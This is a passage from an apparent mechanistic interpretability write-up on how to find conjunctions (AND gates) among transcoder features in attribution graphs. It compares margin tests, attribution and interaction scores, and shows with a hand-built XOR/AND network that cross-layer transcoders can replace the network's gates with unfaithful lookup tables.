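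The number of votes a player has can be a poor guide to its role. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) describes a game in which four players have 47, 46, 5 and 2 votes, and 51 are needed to win. The minimal winning coalitions are the three pairs drawn from the first three players, so the player with 5 votes has the same role as the player with 47. The player with 2 votes is a dummy, meaning its vote never changes the outcome. If the edges in an attribution graph had these weights, the third parent's normalized share would be 5%, and a reader would probably ignore it.

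Listing every minimal set can take a lot of computation. *Solving Weighted Voting Game Design Problems Optimally* (2012) uses a theorem by Sperner to show that the number of minimal winning coalitions among n players is at most the number of ways to choose half of them. This bound is 252 for 10 players, 184,756 for 20, and about 155 million for 30. A game with equal votes can reach it. The algorithm of Marques-Silva and colleagues produces each successive set quickly, but there can still be too many sets to read.

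A formula is sometimes far shorter than a list of all the sufficient sets. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) computes one "complete reason" for a classifier's decision that covers all the sufficient sets, even when there are exponentially many, provided that the classifier is already a suitable logical circuit. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) instead restricts the search to rules of the form "at least M of these N inputs". Considering the inputs in order of weight then reduces an exponential search to a polynomial one. For a target with hundreds of parents, full enumeration is realistic only after grouping them, for example into eight groups, which have 256 combinations.

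### Signs of a conjunction in the graph's structure

Without the thresholds, a reader can't identify a conjunction from the graph's edge sizes alone. Several edges of similar size are a plausible sign of one, because they suggest that no single parent dominates, but equal edges imply only that the parents are all necessary or all unnecessary. Towell and Shavlik give an example of a unit with similar edges that isn't an AND in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*. The unit has a bias of 10.9, three links with weights of about 6.1 and four with weights of about 1.1. Any two of the strong links supply 12.2, so the unit needs two of the three, and no particular one is necessary. The four weak links never affect whether the unit activates, since one strong link plus all four of them supplies only 10.5. An AND can also have edges of very different sizes. A target with edges of 47 and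 5 and an effective threshold of 50 needs both parents.

Parents on separate paths or at separate token positions look more promising, because they probably carry different information. In an acronym example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "say DA_" (an output starting with D and A) receive input from both "Digital" and "Analytics", and inhibiting either group of word features weakens them. An AND would produce this result, but so would a feature that fires for either word and more strongly for both.

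Separate paths may also meet at a logit, which is a plain sum with no threshold of its own. In another case study by Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays. One path carries "sport" and the other "Michael Jordan", and suppressing either has a large effect on the "basketball" logit. The convergence of the two paths there does not show that any feature computes their conjunction.

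When a feature has few parents, each is more likely to be necessary because it tends to supply a larger part of the total. But the θ = 2 feature has only two parents, and either is enough to activate it. A feature with many parents can also be an AND. If it has ten edges of 1 and an effective threshold of 9.5, all ten parents are necessary. Pruning may also have removed some parents from the graph. These signs can help a researcher choose what to investigate, but only the margin or an intervention can establish whether a parent is necessary.

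### Pruned inputs and error nodes

Calculating the margin from the target's activation gives the correct value even when pruning has removed some edges. Suppose pruning leaves only the edges of 47 and 46 from the voting example, with b = 0 and θ = 50. The true pre-activation is 100, so the margin is 50 and neither parent is necessary. Using only the visible edges would give a margin of 93 − 50 = 43, and both parents would wrongly appear necessary.

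Whether pruning can remove an edge from a necessary parent depends on the pruning rule. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* removes every edge whose absolute size is below a fixed cutoff. If the cutoff is no larger than a target's margin, none of the removed edges into that target came from a necessary parent. The influence-based pruning of Ameisen and colleagues does not guarantee this.

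Even an unpruned graph may be incomplete. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential features, on the grounds that the rest are unlikely to matter and large graphs are hard to fit in memory. At a hundred active features per token, a prompt of more than 75 tokens would exceed that limit.

Error nodes are a different kind of missing input. Their edges count toward the pre-activation, so the margin stays correct, but the nodes can't be interpreted. If an error node's edge is at least m, the target depends on something the transcoder failed to capture, and the rule includes a term we can't name. Error nodes can make up a large part of the explanation. For one attempted jailbreak written in scrambled capital letters, Ameisen and colleagues found that almost all the nodes on the obfuscated tokens were error nodes.

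### Negative edges and the meaning of "absent"

Removing a parent with a negative edge raises the pre-activation, so that parent can never pass the margin test. But it affects which positive parents pass, because it acts like a higher threshold. Adding an edge of −2 to the four-parent example and lowering τ to 4.5 leaves the rule unchanged. Without the negative parent, at the same τ, {p2, p3} and {p1, p4} would be sufficient, and p1 would no longer be necessary.

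Towell and Shavlik's subset algorithm handles this in two stages. It first finds groups of positive links whose combined weight exceeds the bias, then looks for the smallest groups of negative links that would cancel each one. The resulting rules have the form "these inputs are active, and no blocking group is fully active". For a target in an attribution graph, the same search would turn the inhibiting parents into explicit NOT conditions.

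An edge measures the effect of setting a parent's activation to zero, but "absent" could also mean that the parent is at its average activation. Suppose p1 has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 1, and the target's margin is 3.5. Setting p1 to zero removes 4 units from the target's pre-activation and silences it. If p1's average activation on ordinary text is 1, setting p1 to that average removes only 3 units, and the target keeps firing. The choice hardly matters for features that are silent on most text, because their average is close to zero, but it matters more for features that are active almost everywhere.

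Shifting the baseline moves part of the input from the edges to the constant. *NN2Rules* (2022) uses such a shift when extracting rules from a network's neurons. It subtracts each input's lowest weight from all of that input's weights and adds it to the bias, so the resulting weights are all at least zero. This simplifies the search for combinations that exceed a threshold.

Instead of setting a feature to zero, Ameisen and colleagues often set it to the negative of its original value, which removes twice its edge. In the four-parent example, doing this to p2 removes 6 units and doing it to p3 removes 4. Either intervention turns the target off even though neither parent is necessary, so this kind of steering can't show that the target needs a particular input.

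### Supernodes as grouped parents

Transcoders often divide one concept among several features, which can make the test miss an AND. Suppose the target with θ = 5 gets an input of 3 from concept A through six features with edges of 0.5 each, while B is still a single feature with an edge of 3. The margin is 1, so B is necessary but none of A's six features is. Treating the six as one parent with an edge of 3 makes both parents necessary, and the test then detects the AND. The test can also give a false positive. If both edges of 3 come from near-duplicate features for the same word, each feature is necessary even though the target depends on only one word.

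Ameisen and colleagues call a group of related features a supernode. In the acronym graph, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The graph shows them as one box because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because none of the automated strategies they tried covered the range of groupings they needed.

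Some groupings that are useful in a diagram are unsuitable for the margin test. For example, supernodes sometimes combine features that have similar output edges. The two inputs of an AND both feed the same target, so grouping this way could put them in one supernode and hide the conjunction. Edges between supernodes are also averages over the target's features, each of which has its own threshold. The test therefore needs grouped parents but a single target feature, with the parents' original edges added together.

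Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by where they activate across a small set of related prompts. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", their method placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in eight supernodes, such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". A human-made version used 21 features in five supernodes. To test the groups, they suppressed the features for another state and amplified those for Texas. The model's answer changed to Austin for 40 of 49 states with their groups, 38 with the human-made ones and none with random features. This is good evidence that the groups capture the concepts in their names, but it doesn't establish that a group's members can substitute for one another as inputs to a particular target, which adding their edges assumes. The other 724 features are ungrouped, and some may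 belong to the same concepts.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the features. The paper acknowledges that its grouping ignores layer, token position and the flow of attribution between features. If a target needs the same word at two different positions, this grouping could merge the two inputs into one.

### Parents that feed one another

The margin test counts only a parent's direct edge and holds the other parents fixed. In the model, removing one parent may also weaken another. Suppose p2 in the four-parent example provides the input that p3 needs to fire. Removing p2 then takes away both p2's 3 units and p3's 2 units. The total of 5 exceeds the margin of 3.5, so the target stops firing, even though p2's edge of 3 is below the margin.

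A conjunction can also be less informative when its parents are dependent. If A and B are both necessary but B fires whenever A does, the rule "A and B" is in practice the same as "A". A researcher can detect this by checking the edges between the parents, running the test with B as the target, and looking for prompts on which only one of them fires.

### Frozen normalization and attention

The local replacement model keeps the normalization denominators fixed, but removing a feature from the real model can change them. Suppose removing p1 makes the denominator 10% smaller. The contributions of p2, p3 and p4 then grow from a total of 6 to about 6.7. If the effective threshold of 6.5 comes only from θ and the encoder bias, it doesn't change, so the target fires without p1, even though p1 appeared necessary in the local replacement model.

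Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the local replacement model predicts the real model's response to changes. One layer after a change, the predicted and real responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over later layers. They suspect that the fixed denominators contribute to errors in effect sizes. The margin test depends on sizes, so a close result, such as an edge of 3 against a margin of 3.5, deserves little confidence.

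Silencing a target in an experiment that freezes the same quantities confirms only the test's arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct effects between features are "nearly forced" to match the graph when attention stays frozen, and certain to match if the intervention extends to the target's layer. An independent check has to let normalization, attention and intermediate features respond to the intervention.

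Attention can also contain a conjunction that the test cannot detect. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, and the model predicts "Sally". The model attends to "Sally" because the word before "Sally" matches the current word. The prediction depends on both occurrences of "Aunt" as well as on "Sally", but the graph shows only edges from "Sally" features to the output. A newer type of graph on Neuronpedia, available for the model Qwen3-1.7B, provides some of the missing information. It has nodes for attention and lists the pairs of features, one at each position, that contribute most to a node's attention from one position to the other.

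### Silent features close to their thresholds

The graph omits silent features, whose margins m are zero or negative. Removing parent j changes the margin to m − A_j, so it activates a silent feature exactly when A_j < m. The parent's edge must therefore be negative and larger in size than m. For instance, if a feature has a margin of −0.1, removing a parent with an edge of −0.5 raises the margin to 0.4 and the feature fires.

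Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, since these can help explain a model's behavior. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features, so explaining why the model answers a question, sometimes wrongly, requires explaining why features that don't appear in the graph are inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. That approach needs a suitable pair of prompts, whereas a search for features close to activating could work from a single prompt.

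The margin could reduce the computation needed for such a search. A transcoder's encoder already computes the pre-activation of every feature, so a researcher could select the silent features with small shortfalls and calculate incoming edges only for those. Any negative edge below m would identify a candidate without an ablation experiment. The researcher should measure the shortfall relative to each feature's threshold or typical activation, because features differ in scale. Many candidates would still be uninteresting, since JumpReLU thresholds exist partly to remove weak false positives.

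Ablation cannot activate a conjunction that lacks a positive input. With only A active, the θ = 5 feature has a pre-activation of 3 and a margin of −2, and there is no inhibiting parent to remove. The margin gives the size of the shortfall but does not identify B as the missing input. Searching the virtual weights for possible missing parents produces many false candidates, because weights can be large even between features that are never active together, as Ameisen and colleagues found. Finding B usually requires other prompts on which the feature fires.

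## How attribution and interaction scores divide credit for a conjunction

The margin test sorts parents into necessary and unnecessary ones. Many attribution methods instead give each input a number, its share of the credit for an output. These methods are easy to compare on a single target, because its activation depends only on a sum. Let S be the sum of all its edges, and let g(s) be its activation when the active parents supply a total of s:

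g(s) = b + s if b + s > θ, otherwise 0

In the two-parent example, g(6) = 6 at both θ = 5 and θ = 2, but g(3) is 0 at θ = 5 (the AND) and 3 at θ = 2 (the OR). A score can distinguish the AND from the OR only if it depends on g(3).

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The slope of g is 1 wherever the target is active, so an edge equals the slope times the parent's input, a score usually called gradient × input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates its main weakness with a ReLU unit that has a bias of −10. When the input is just above 10, the output is barely above zero, but gradient × input assigns slightly more than 10 to the input and −10 to the bias. For the same reason, a ReLU feature with an activation of 1 can have incoming edges of 3.

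Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one. On a straight path from zero, all the parents grow together from nothing to their recorded strengths. At a fraction α of the way, the target receives αS, so parent i's score is

A_i × ∫₀¹ g′(αS) dα = (A_i / S) × (g(S) − g(0))

The integral is the same for every parent, so the method divides the change in activation in proportion to the edges. In the four-parent example, the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% whether the effective threshold is 1, 6.5 or 9. In the two-parent example, each parent gets 3 at both thresholds.

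This formula includes a JumpReLU feature's jump in the change in g. A program that samples slopes along the path will miss the jump, since the slope is 0 just below the threshold and 1 just above it. At θ = 5, the target is active for only the last sixth of the path, so each parent gets 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. The scores then sum to 1, the margin above the threshold, instead of the activation of 6. The threshold now affects the total but still doesn't affect the proportions.

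The "Rescale" rule in DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, multiplies each input by the unit's change in output divided by its change in input. For a single target, this is the same formula. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the two methods as converging for small changes in the input, but they agree exactly for one thresholded sum.

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, including the choice of path. If A grows to full strength before B starts, the credit at θ = 5 is 0 for A and 6 for B. At θ = 2 it is still 3 for each, so the order changes the credit only for the AND at θ = 5.

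### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, credits each parent with the change in output it causes when the parents are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. When the output is whether the target fires, the credit in each order goes to the parent that takes the sum past the threshold. In the four-parent example, p1 gets the credit in 14 of the 24 orders, p2 in 6, and p3 and p4 in 2 each.

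| Parent | Edge | Edge share | Shapley value for firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 4 | 40% | 7/12 (58%) |
| p2 | 3 | 30% | 1/4 (25%) |
| p3 | 2 | 20% | 1/12 (8%) |
| p4 | 1 | 10% | 1/12 (8%) |

The Shapley values reflect the firing rule, p1 AND (p2 OR (p3 AND p4)). The necessary parent, p1, gets more than its edge share. p3 and p4 get equal credit because they have the same role in the rule, even though the edge from one is twice as large as the edge from the other.

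*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) attributes to Owen a result that helps explain why the two methods differ. Halfway along its path, integrated gradients sets every parent to half strength, so the sum is 5 and the target does not fire. The Shapley value comes from a similar integral, but at the halfway point each parent is either fully on or fully off with equal probability. Only some of those combinations make the target fire, so the Shapley value depends on which groups of parents are sufficient.

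Even so, Shapley values cannot distinguish an AND from an OR. In the two-parent example, each parent gets half the credit for firing and 3 units of the activation at either threshold. The same problem occurs with unequal edges. If the effective threshold of the four-parent target falls from 6.5 to 3.5, its rule becomes p1 OR (p2 AND (p3 OR p4)). p1 was necessary and is now sufficient by itself but no longer necessary, yet all four Shapley values for firing are unchanged. The change swaps the effective threshold and the margin, which were 6.5 and 3.5.

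*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals. If the effect of wind speed depends on temperature, one can still compute a contribution for each feature, but one cannot detect the interaction from those contributions alone.

### RevealCancel and the min(x, y) example

DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, for dependencies that don't show up under proportional credit. Shrikumar and colleagues explain the rule with min(x, y), the smaller of two inputs. For nonnegative inputs, min(x, y) is a graded form of AND because it is zero if either input is zero. A network can compute it as x − ReLU(x − y).

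Suppose x = 5 and y = 3. The ReLU receives 5 from x and −3 from y, and outputs 2. The Rescale rule credits x with 5 and y with −3 of that output. The network then subtracts the ReLU's output from x, which leaves x with a credit of 5 − 5 = 0 and y with 0 − (−3) = 3. The smaller input gets all the credit, even though the output would be zero without the larger one. Integrated gradients gives the same result.

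RevealCancel groups the ReLU's inputs into a positive total and a negative total, and gives each total its Shapley value. The positive input of 5 raises the ReLU's output by 5 when added first and by 2 when added second, for an average of 3.5. The negative input changes the output by 0 when added first and by −3 when added second, for an average of −1.5. After the final subtraction, x gets a credit of 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and y gets 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5.

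This works because the two inputs reach the ReLU with opposite signs. Both parents in an AND usually support the target, so RevealCancel puts them in the same total and divides their credit in proportion to the edges. In the two-parent example, each still gets 3 at either threshold. The rule can reveal a dependence between a supporting parent and an inhibiting one, but not between two supporting parents.

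RevealCancel can still help with an AND that a network computes over several layers. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on simulated DNA, and one of its tasks was to detect whether a sequence contained the binding patterns of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. Integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes failed to credit the TAL1 pattern, although the answer depended on both patterns. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. That layer must have had neurons with both positive and negative inputs, because DeepLIFT's Rescale and RevealCancel rules are otherwise identical.

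Shrikumar and colleagues sometimes prefer the Rescale rule for silent units. Suppose a JumpReLU feature with θ = 5 and no constant input receives 6 from supporting parents and −4 from an inhibiting one, so it stays silent. The Rescale rule gives no credit to any parent, while RevealCancel gives 3 to the supporting parents and −3 to the inhibiting one. If inputs below the threshold are noise, zero is the better answer. But the nonzero scores are more useful for finding features that a single ablation would activate, as removing the inhibiting parent would here.

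### The discrete pair interaction

Scoring pairs directly solves the problem in the two-parent example. For parents i and j, the discrete pair interaction is

g(all) − g(without i) − g(without j) + g(without both)

Here g(all) is the activation with every parent active. If i and j contribute separately, the four terms cancel. At θ = 5 the interaction is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6, which is the whole activation, and at θ = 2 it is 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0. The score therefore distinguishes two features that have identical attribution graphs. For the ReLU feature with b = −5, the interaction is 1, which is also the whole activation. Scoring whether the target fires, instead of how strongly, gives 1 for the AND (θ = 5) and −1 for the OR (θ = 2).

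The interaction between two parents can depend on which other parents are active. In the four-parent example, the interaction between p3 and p4 for firing is 1 when p2 is silent but 0 when p2 is active, because the target then fires whether or not p3 and p4 are active. With all other parents active, the interaction between p1 and p2 is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, even though p1 and p2 form a minimal firing set. A pair interaction of zero on one prompt therefore doesn't rule out a conjunction.

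*Faith-Shap* (2022) describes this quantity as the interaction between two inputs in the presence of a particular set of other inputs. Several published indices average it over all such sets, with different weights.

### Harsanyi dividends and the Shapley-Taylor index

A Harsanyi dividend is the part of a group's output that its smaller subgroups don't account for. For a pair, it is the pair interaction with every other parent silent. For a larger group, it is the same alternating sum taken over all the group's subsets. The dividends of a group and all its subsets add up to the group's output, so the full list of dividends determines the firing rule.

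An AND has one nonzero dividend, which belongs to the full set of its inputs. Game theorists call such a function a unanimity game, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes it as a game determined entirely by one pure interaction among all its members. The four-parent target has three nonzero dividends for firing: 1 for {p1, p2}, 1 for {p1, p3, p4}, and −1 for all four together. The first two belong to the minimal firing sets, and the third corrects for counting both sets when all the parents are active. Dividing each dividend equally among the parents in its set gives the Shapley values, so p1 receives 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 = 7/12.

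A feature with n parents can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 dividends. The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues reports scores only for groups up to a chosen size. If the limit is pairs, each parent's own score is the output it produces alone, and the index splits the dividends of larger groups among the pairs they contain. An AND of three parents therefore appears as three pair scores of 1/3 each.

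A list of edges can leave out the rule for when the target feature fires. Suppose three parents each have an edge of 3. If the target's effective threshold is 1, any one active parent is enough to make it fire. If the threshold is 5, it needs any two, and if the threshold is 8, it needs all three.

| Score for firing | Any one (τ = 1) | Any two (τ = 5) | All three (τ = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, each parent | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
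| Pair interaction, third parent active | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index, each pair | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor index, each pair | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Dividends: single, pair, triple | 1, −1, 1 | 0, 1, −2 | 0, 0, 1 |

The Shapley-Taylor index gives the same pair scores whether a target needs any two of its three parents or all three. The Shapley interaction index, an older average of pair interactions, separates these cases but gives zero for "any two", as if the parents did not interact. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) discusses this problem for targets that need at least k of n inputs. With ten equal parents, the Shapley interaction index is zero for every requirement from two to nine parents, while the Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/45 for every requirement from two to ten. Neither index can reliably replace finding the minimal firing sets.

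Dhamdhere and colleagues also applied their index to a classifier of film reviews. In a sentence saying that fans of the whodunit "won't be disappointed", the interaction between the negation and the word it modified made up 78% of the total change in the classifier's score. Scoring each word individually would have split that effect between the two.

### Second derivatives at a threshold

For smooth functions, the usual measure of interaction is the mixed second derivative, an entry of the Hessian matrix that measures how the slope in one input changes as another input increases. But g is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold. A Hessian calculated on the recorded prompt will therefore show no interaction between any two parents of an active target, even if the target is a perfect AND.

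Integrated Hessians extends the method of integrated gradients to pairs by collecting second derivatives along the path from the reference input. The path to an AND's recorded input crosses the threshold, so the exact integral is not zero. For a JumpReLU feature with b = 0, the formula in Butler and colleagues works out to

A_i A_j θ / S²

for each ordering of i and j. In the two-parent example this is 1.25 at θ = 5 and 0.5 at θ = 2. The score responds to the threshold, but it is positive for the OR as well, where the discrete pair interaction in the activation is zero. Any positive threshold gives a positive score, since all the parents are weak at the start of the path and cannot activate the target even if each could do so at full strength. The scores for different pairs also follow the products of their edges, so they do not identify which pairs are sufficient.

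Butler and colleagues tested second-order scores on 500 noisy samples from a known function that included products such as x₅x₆ and x₆x₇x₈, and they recovered the correct pattern of interactions. But those products and the fitted model were smooth. Sampling the Hessian of a ReLU or JumpReLU feature will almost always miss the threshold and return zero, so the calculation has to handle the threshold explicitly or replace it with a smooth curve.

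### When these scores need more model runs

None of the calculations so far requires running the language model again, because the unpruned edges, b and θ determine g for a single target in the local replacement model. With 20 parents, computing every Shapley value or dividend means evaluating g on about a million combinations of parents, and each evaluation is just a sum and a comparison.

When a target has hundreds of parents, a researcher can sample random orders or first choose a smaller set of parents. Dhamdhere and colleagues sometimes select inputs with high integrated gradients before calculating interactions. For a transcoder target, this would mean keeping only the parents with the largest edges, which can remove a parent that matters despite its small edge. In the voting example with 47, 46, 5 and 2 votes, the player with 5 votes has the same Shapley value as the player with 47.

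Measuring an effect that passes through several layers takes more model runs, because removing a feature can change other features, attention and normalization in ways the graph does not record. Each pair needs the original run, a run without i, a run without j and a run without both. A researcher can reuse the single-removal runs across pairs, but each pair needs its own run without both features.

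The answer can also depend on where one measures the effect. A and B have no interaction in the activation of the θ = 2 feature. But if a later feature fires only when that activation is higher than either parent produces alone, A and B have an interaction of 1 for the later feature's firing.

### Attention scores and polynomial decoders

Some models of a network's computation include products of features, so each pair has a term of its own. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this approach for attention. An attention head compares the vector at the current position, the query side, with the vector at an earlier position, the key side. The resulting score, before the head normalizes it across positions, is linear in each vector. Writing both vectors as sums of features turns the score into a sum of terms

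a_q a_k (v_qᵀ W_QK v_k)

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Here a_q and a_k are the activations of a query-side and a key-side feature, v_q and v_k are their directions, and W_QK is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. Removing either feature eliminates the term. If one applies the discrete pair interaction to the attention score, the result is exactly this term, so the interaction is visible without any ablation.

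Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions, for query and key. When Claude 3.5 Haiku checks the statement that a banana is yellow, one group of heads has positive terms for "yellow" on the query side with "banana" on the key side, and negative terms for "red" with "banana". Another group has the opposite signs. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of both groups changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". This confirms that the color matters, but the experiment changed only the query side. The researchers intervened on both sides for a prompt asking for the opposite of the French word "petit". Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side reduced the prediction of "large" in French, and suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

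We still can't tell from a list of products whether a head needs several of them at once. For a text about "Aunt Mary Sue", the head scores included one interaction involving the name "Mary" and another involving names of aunts and uncles. Attention depends on the sum of such terms and on the scores of competing positions. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains the scores but does not directly explain this competition. To find out whether the head needs both interactions, one would have to compare the sum with the scores at other positions, much as the margin test compares edges with a threshold.

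*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the standard encoder of a sparse autoencoder but adds terms to the decoder for products of two or three active features. In one example, a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature together add a direction associated with Starbucks, which an ordinary decoder could represent only with the sum of the two or a dedicated feature. All the pairs and triples share a small set of interaction directions to limit the number of parameters, and the extra terms add about 3% to the size of the autoencoder for GPT-2 Small.

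Across four language models, PolySAE improved the average F1 score of single-feature classifiers by about 8%, with similar reconstruction error. The strength of the learned pair terms was almost uncorrelated with how often the two features occurred together (r = 0.06), so the terms do not simply reflect common combinations. By contrast, the covariance of ordinary SAE features correlated strongly with co-occurrence (r = 0.82). A language model rated 70,000 of the pairs and gave 8,550 of them (12%) a score above 0.9 for matching the combined concept.

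Koromilas and colleagues also report that their interaction directions can steer GPT-2. Across 324 prompt-concept combinations, steering improved the rank of the intended word in 230 and worsened it in 3. However, the vectors they added were sums of the two features' ordinary decoder directions and did not include the direction of the product term, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the quality of the individual features than for the pair terms.

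PolySAE's products also model a different step: they describe how active features combine to reconstruct a vector, whereas a conjunction in an attribution graph is hidden in the step that activates a feature. Each PolySAE feature still activates through a linear encoder followed by a nonlinear selection step, so its inputs can be jointly necessary without any product term showing it. Products can express a threshold rule when each parent is either on or off, because the dividends are then the coefficients of a polynomial. The four-parent rule is p1p2 + p1p3p4 − p1p2p3p4, whose last term has four factors, one more than PolySAE's decoder allows.

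### Interactions at MLP neurons

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies interaction scores to the neurons of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reconstructs several layers at once from one set of features. The paper treats a neuron's output as its activation function applied to a bias plus a sum of feature contributions, which has the same form as g, and calculates Shapley-Taylor scores for pairs of features. According to the paper, researchers had not previously applied standard interaction measures to SAE or crosscoder features.

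Calculating these scores for every neuron takes a lot of compute, so the paper also proposes a metric that needs less. It finds the feature with the largest input to a neuron, then scores every other feature by multiplying the size of that feature's input by the strength of the neuron's output weights. The paper leaves out the bias because it is the same for all features, but the bias helps determine whether features interact. If a ReLU neuron receives two inputs of 3, the pair interaction is 1 with a bias of −5 and 0 with no bias, while the metric is the same in both cases. The metric is better understood as an upper limit on the interaction than as a measurement.

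In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature input to a neuron made up only 30% of the neuron's total input on average, ignoring signs. Keeping just that feature at each neuron preserved 10% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's performance. Training with a penalty on the other inputs raised this to 63%. Explanations based on one feature per neuron therefore leave out most of what an ordinary crosscoder captures. We can't tell from these results how much of the loss comes from conjunctions, because removing the other features also removes contributions that are purely additive.

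Bushnaq and colleagues studied a similar question for the components into which they divide a model's weights. Attributions alone do not describe how components combine, so they made a first attempt to find nonlinear interactions by scoring pairs of components on whether they feed the same neurons and are strongly active at the same time. In the first layer, most scores were much smaller than a component's score with itself, and many of the large ones involved either closely related components or a few that interacted with almost everything. The second layer had many more interactions.

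Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that training should discourage interactions between unrelated circuits in the same MLP, because the circuits would interfere with each other. If the same applies to transcoder features, a researcher might need to test only a small fraction of the possible pairs. But Bushnaq and colleagues call their measure crude. It does not include the neurons' biases or check whether the inputs together activate a neuron that neither would activate alone.

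## Networks with known logic and whether transcoders keep the model's gates

Even when the margin test and the interaction scores show that a transcoder feature is an AND gate, the language model may not contain the same gate. A transcoder is trained only to reproduce the MLP's outputs, and different computations can produce the same outputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this the problem of mechanistic faithfulness and compares it to sorting algorithms, which reach the same sorted list by different steps. Nobody knows the steps a large language model actually takes, so the clearest tests use small networks with known logic.

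### A hand-built AND gate

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a small network with hand-set weights that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and the first layer has four neurons (the h here is a neuron, not a pre-activation):

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

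g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and f is 0 because its pre-activation is −3. If a and b are equal, both pre-activations are −1 and both neurons output 0. The sum e + f is therefore 1 when a XOR b is true and 0 otherwise, and g + h does the same for c and d.

| XORs that are true | e + f + g + h | Pre-activation of i | Output of i |
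|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron i is an AND gate. When it fires, its two active parents each have an edge of 1, and its margin is also 1, so removing either parent brings the pre-activation to exactly 0 and the neuron stops firing. The first-layer neurons are AND gates too. For example, e fires only if a is true and b is false.

### The lookup table in the CLT

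The study trained a JumpReLU cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. The CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure, none of its second-layer features ever fired. Eight first-layer features produced all the outputs, using their second set of decoder vectors to write the output of i directly.

These eight features form a lookup table. Four correspond to the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, such as a and c true with b and d false. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false, and their negative decoder weights cancel what the first four would otherwise write. One feature is active when the expression is true, and two or three when it is false.

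The AND between the two XORs has no counterpart in this CLT. Its attribution graph would have edges from the raw inputs to the lookup features and from those features to the output. A margin test on the lookup features could find only conjunctions of raw inputs, and some of these would have no equivalent in the network. For example, no neuron detects that a and b are both true, but a CLT needs something like this to recognize that a XOR b is false. Readers would also get no warning from error nodes, because the reconstruction is perfect and the graph would have none.

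Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept the gate. The second-layer encoder had nonzero weights only for e, f, g and h, and its features fired only when the whole expression was true. A per-layer transcoder has to predict the second layer's output from the second layer's input, so it can't skip the intermediate results in this way.

### Why the sparsity penalty favors the shortcut

The penalty used to train CLTs mainly discourages active features, so letting an already active first-layer feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty. With TopK it adds nothing, because TopK limits only the number of active features. The JumpReLU penalty does include decoder vectors, but it uses the length of all a feature's decoder vectors concatenated. One feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 has a concatenated length of √2, about 1.4, whereas two features with one such vector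 each have a total length of 2.

Shallow networks often need far more units than deep ones, which creates pressure in the other direction. An AND of ten XORs takes 21 neurons in the two-layer design, but 1,024 input combinations make it true, and a lookup table needs a feature for each. However, the penalty depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many exist. A lookup table with one active feature per input therefore incurs only a small penalty, as long as the CLT has enough features.

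The study suggests adding up the length of each decoder vector, which would remove the discount for writing to several layers, but it did not train CLTs this way. Another researcher who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Other proposals include letting a feature write only to the next few layers, which would limit the shortcut but not eliminate it.

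### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

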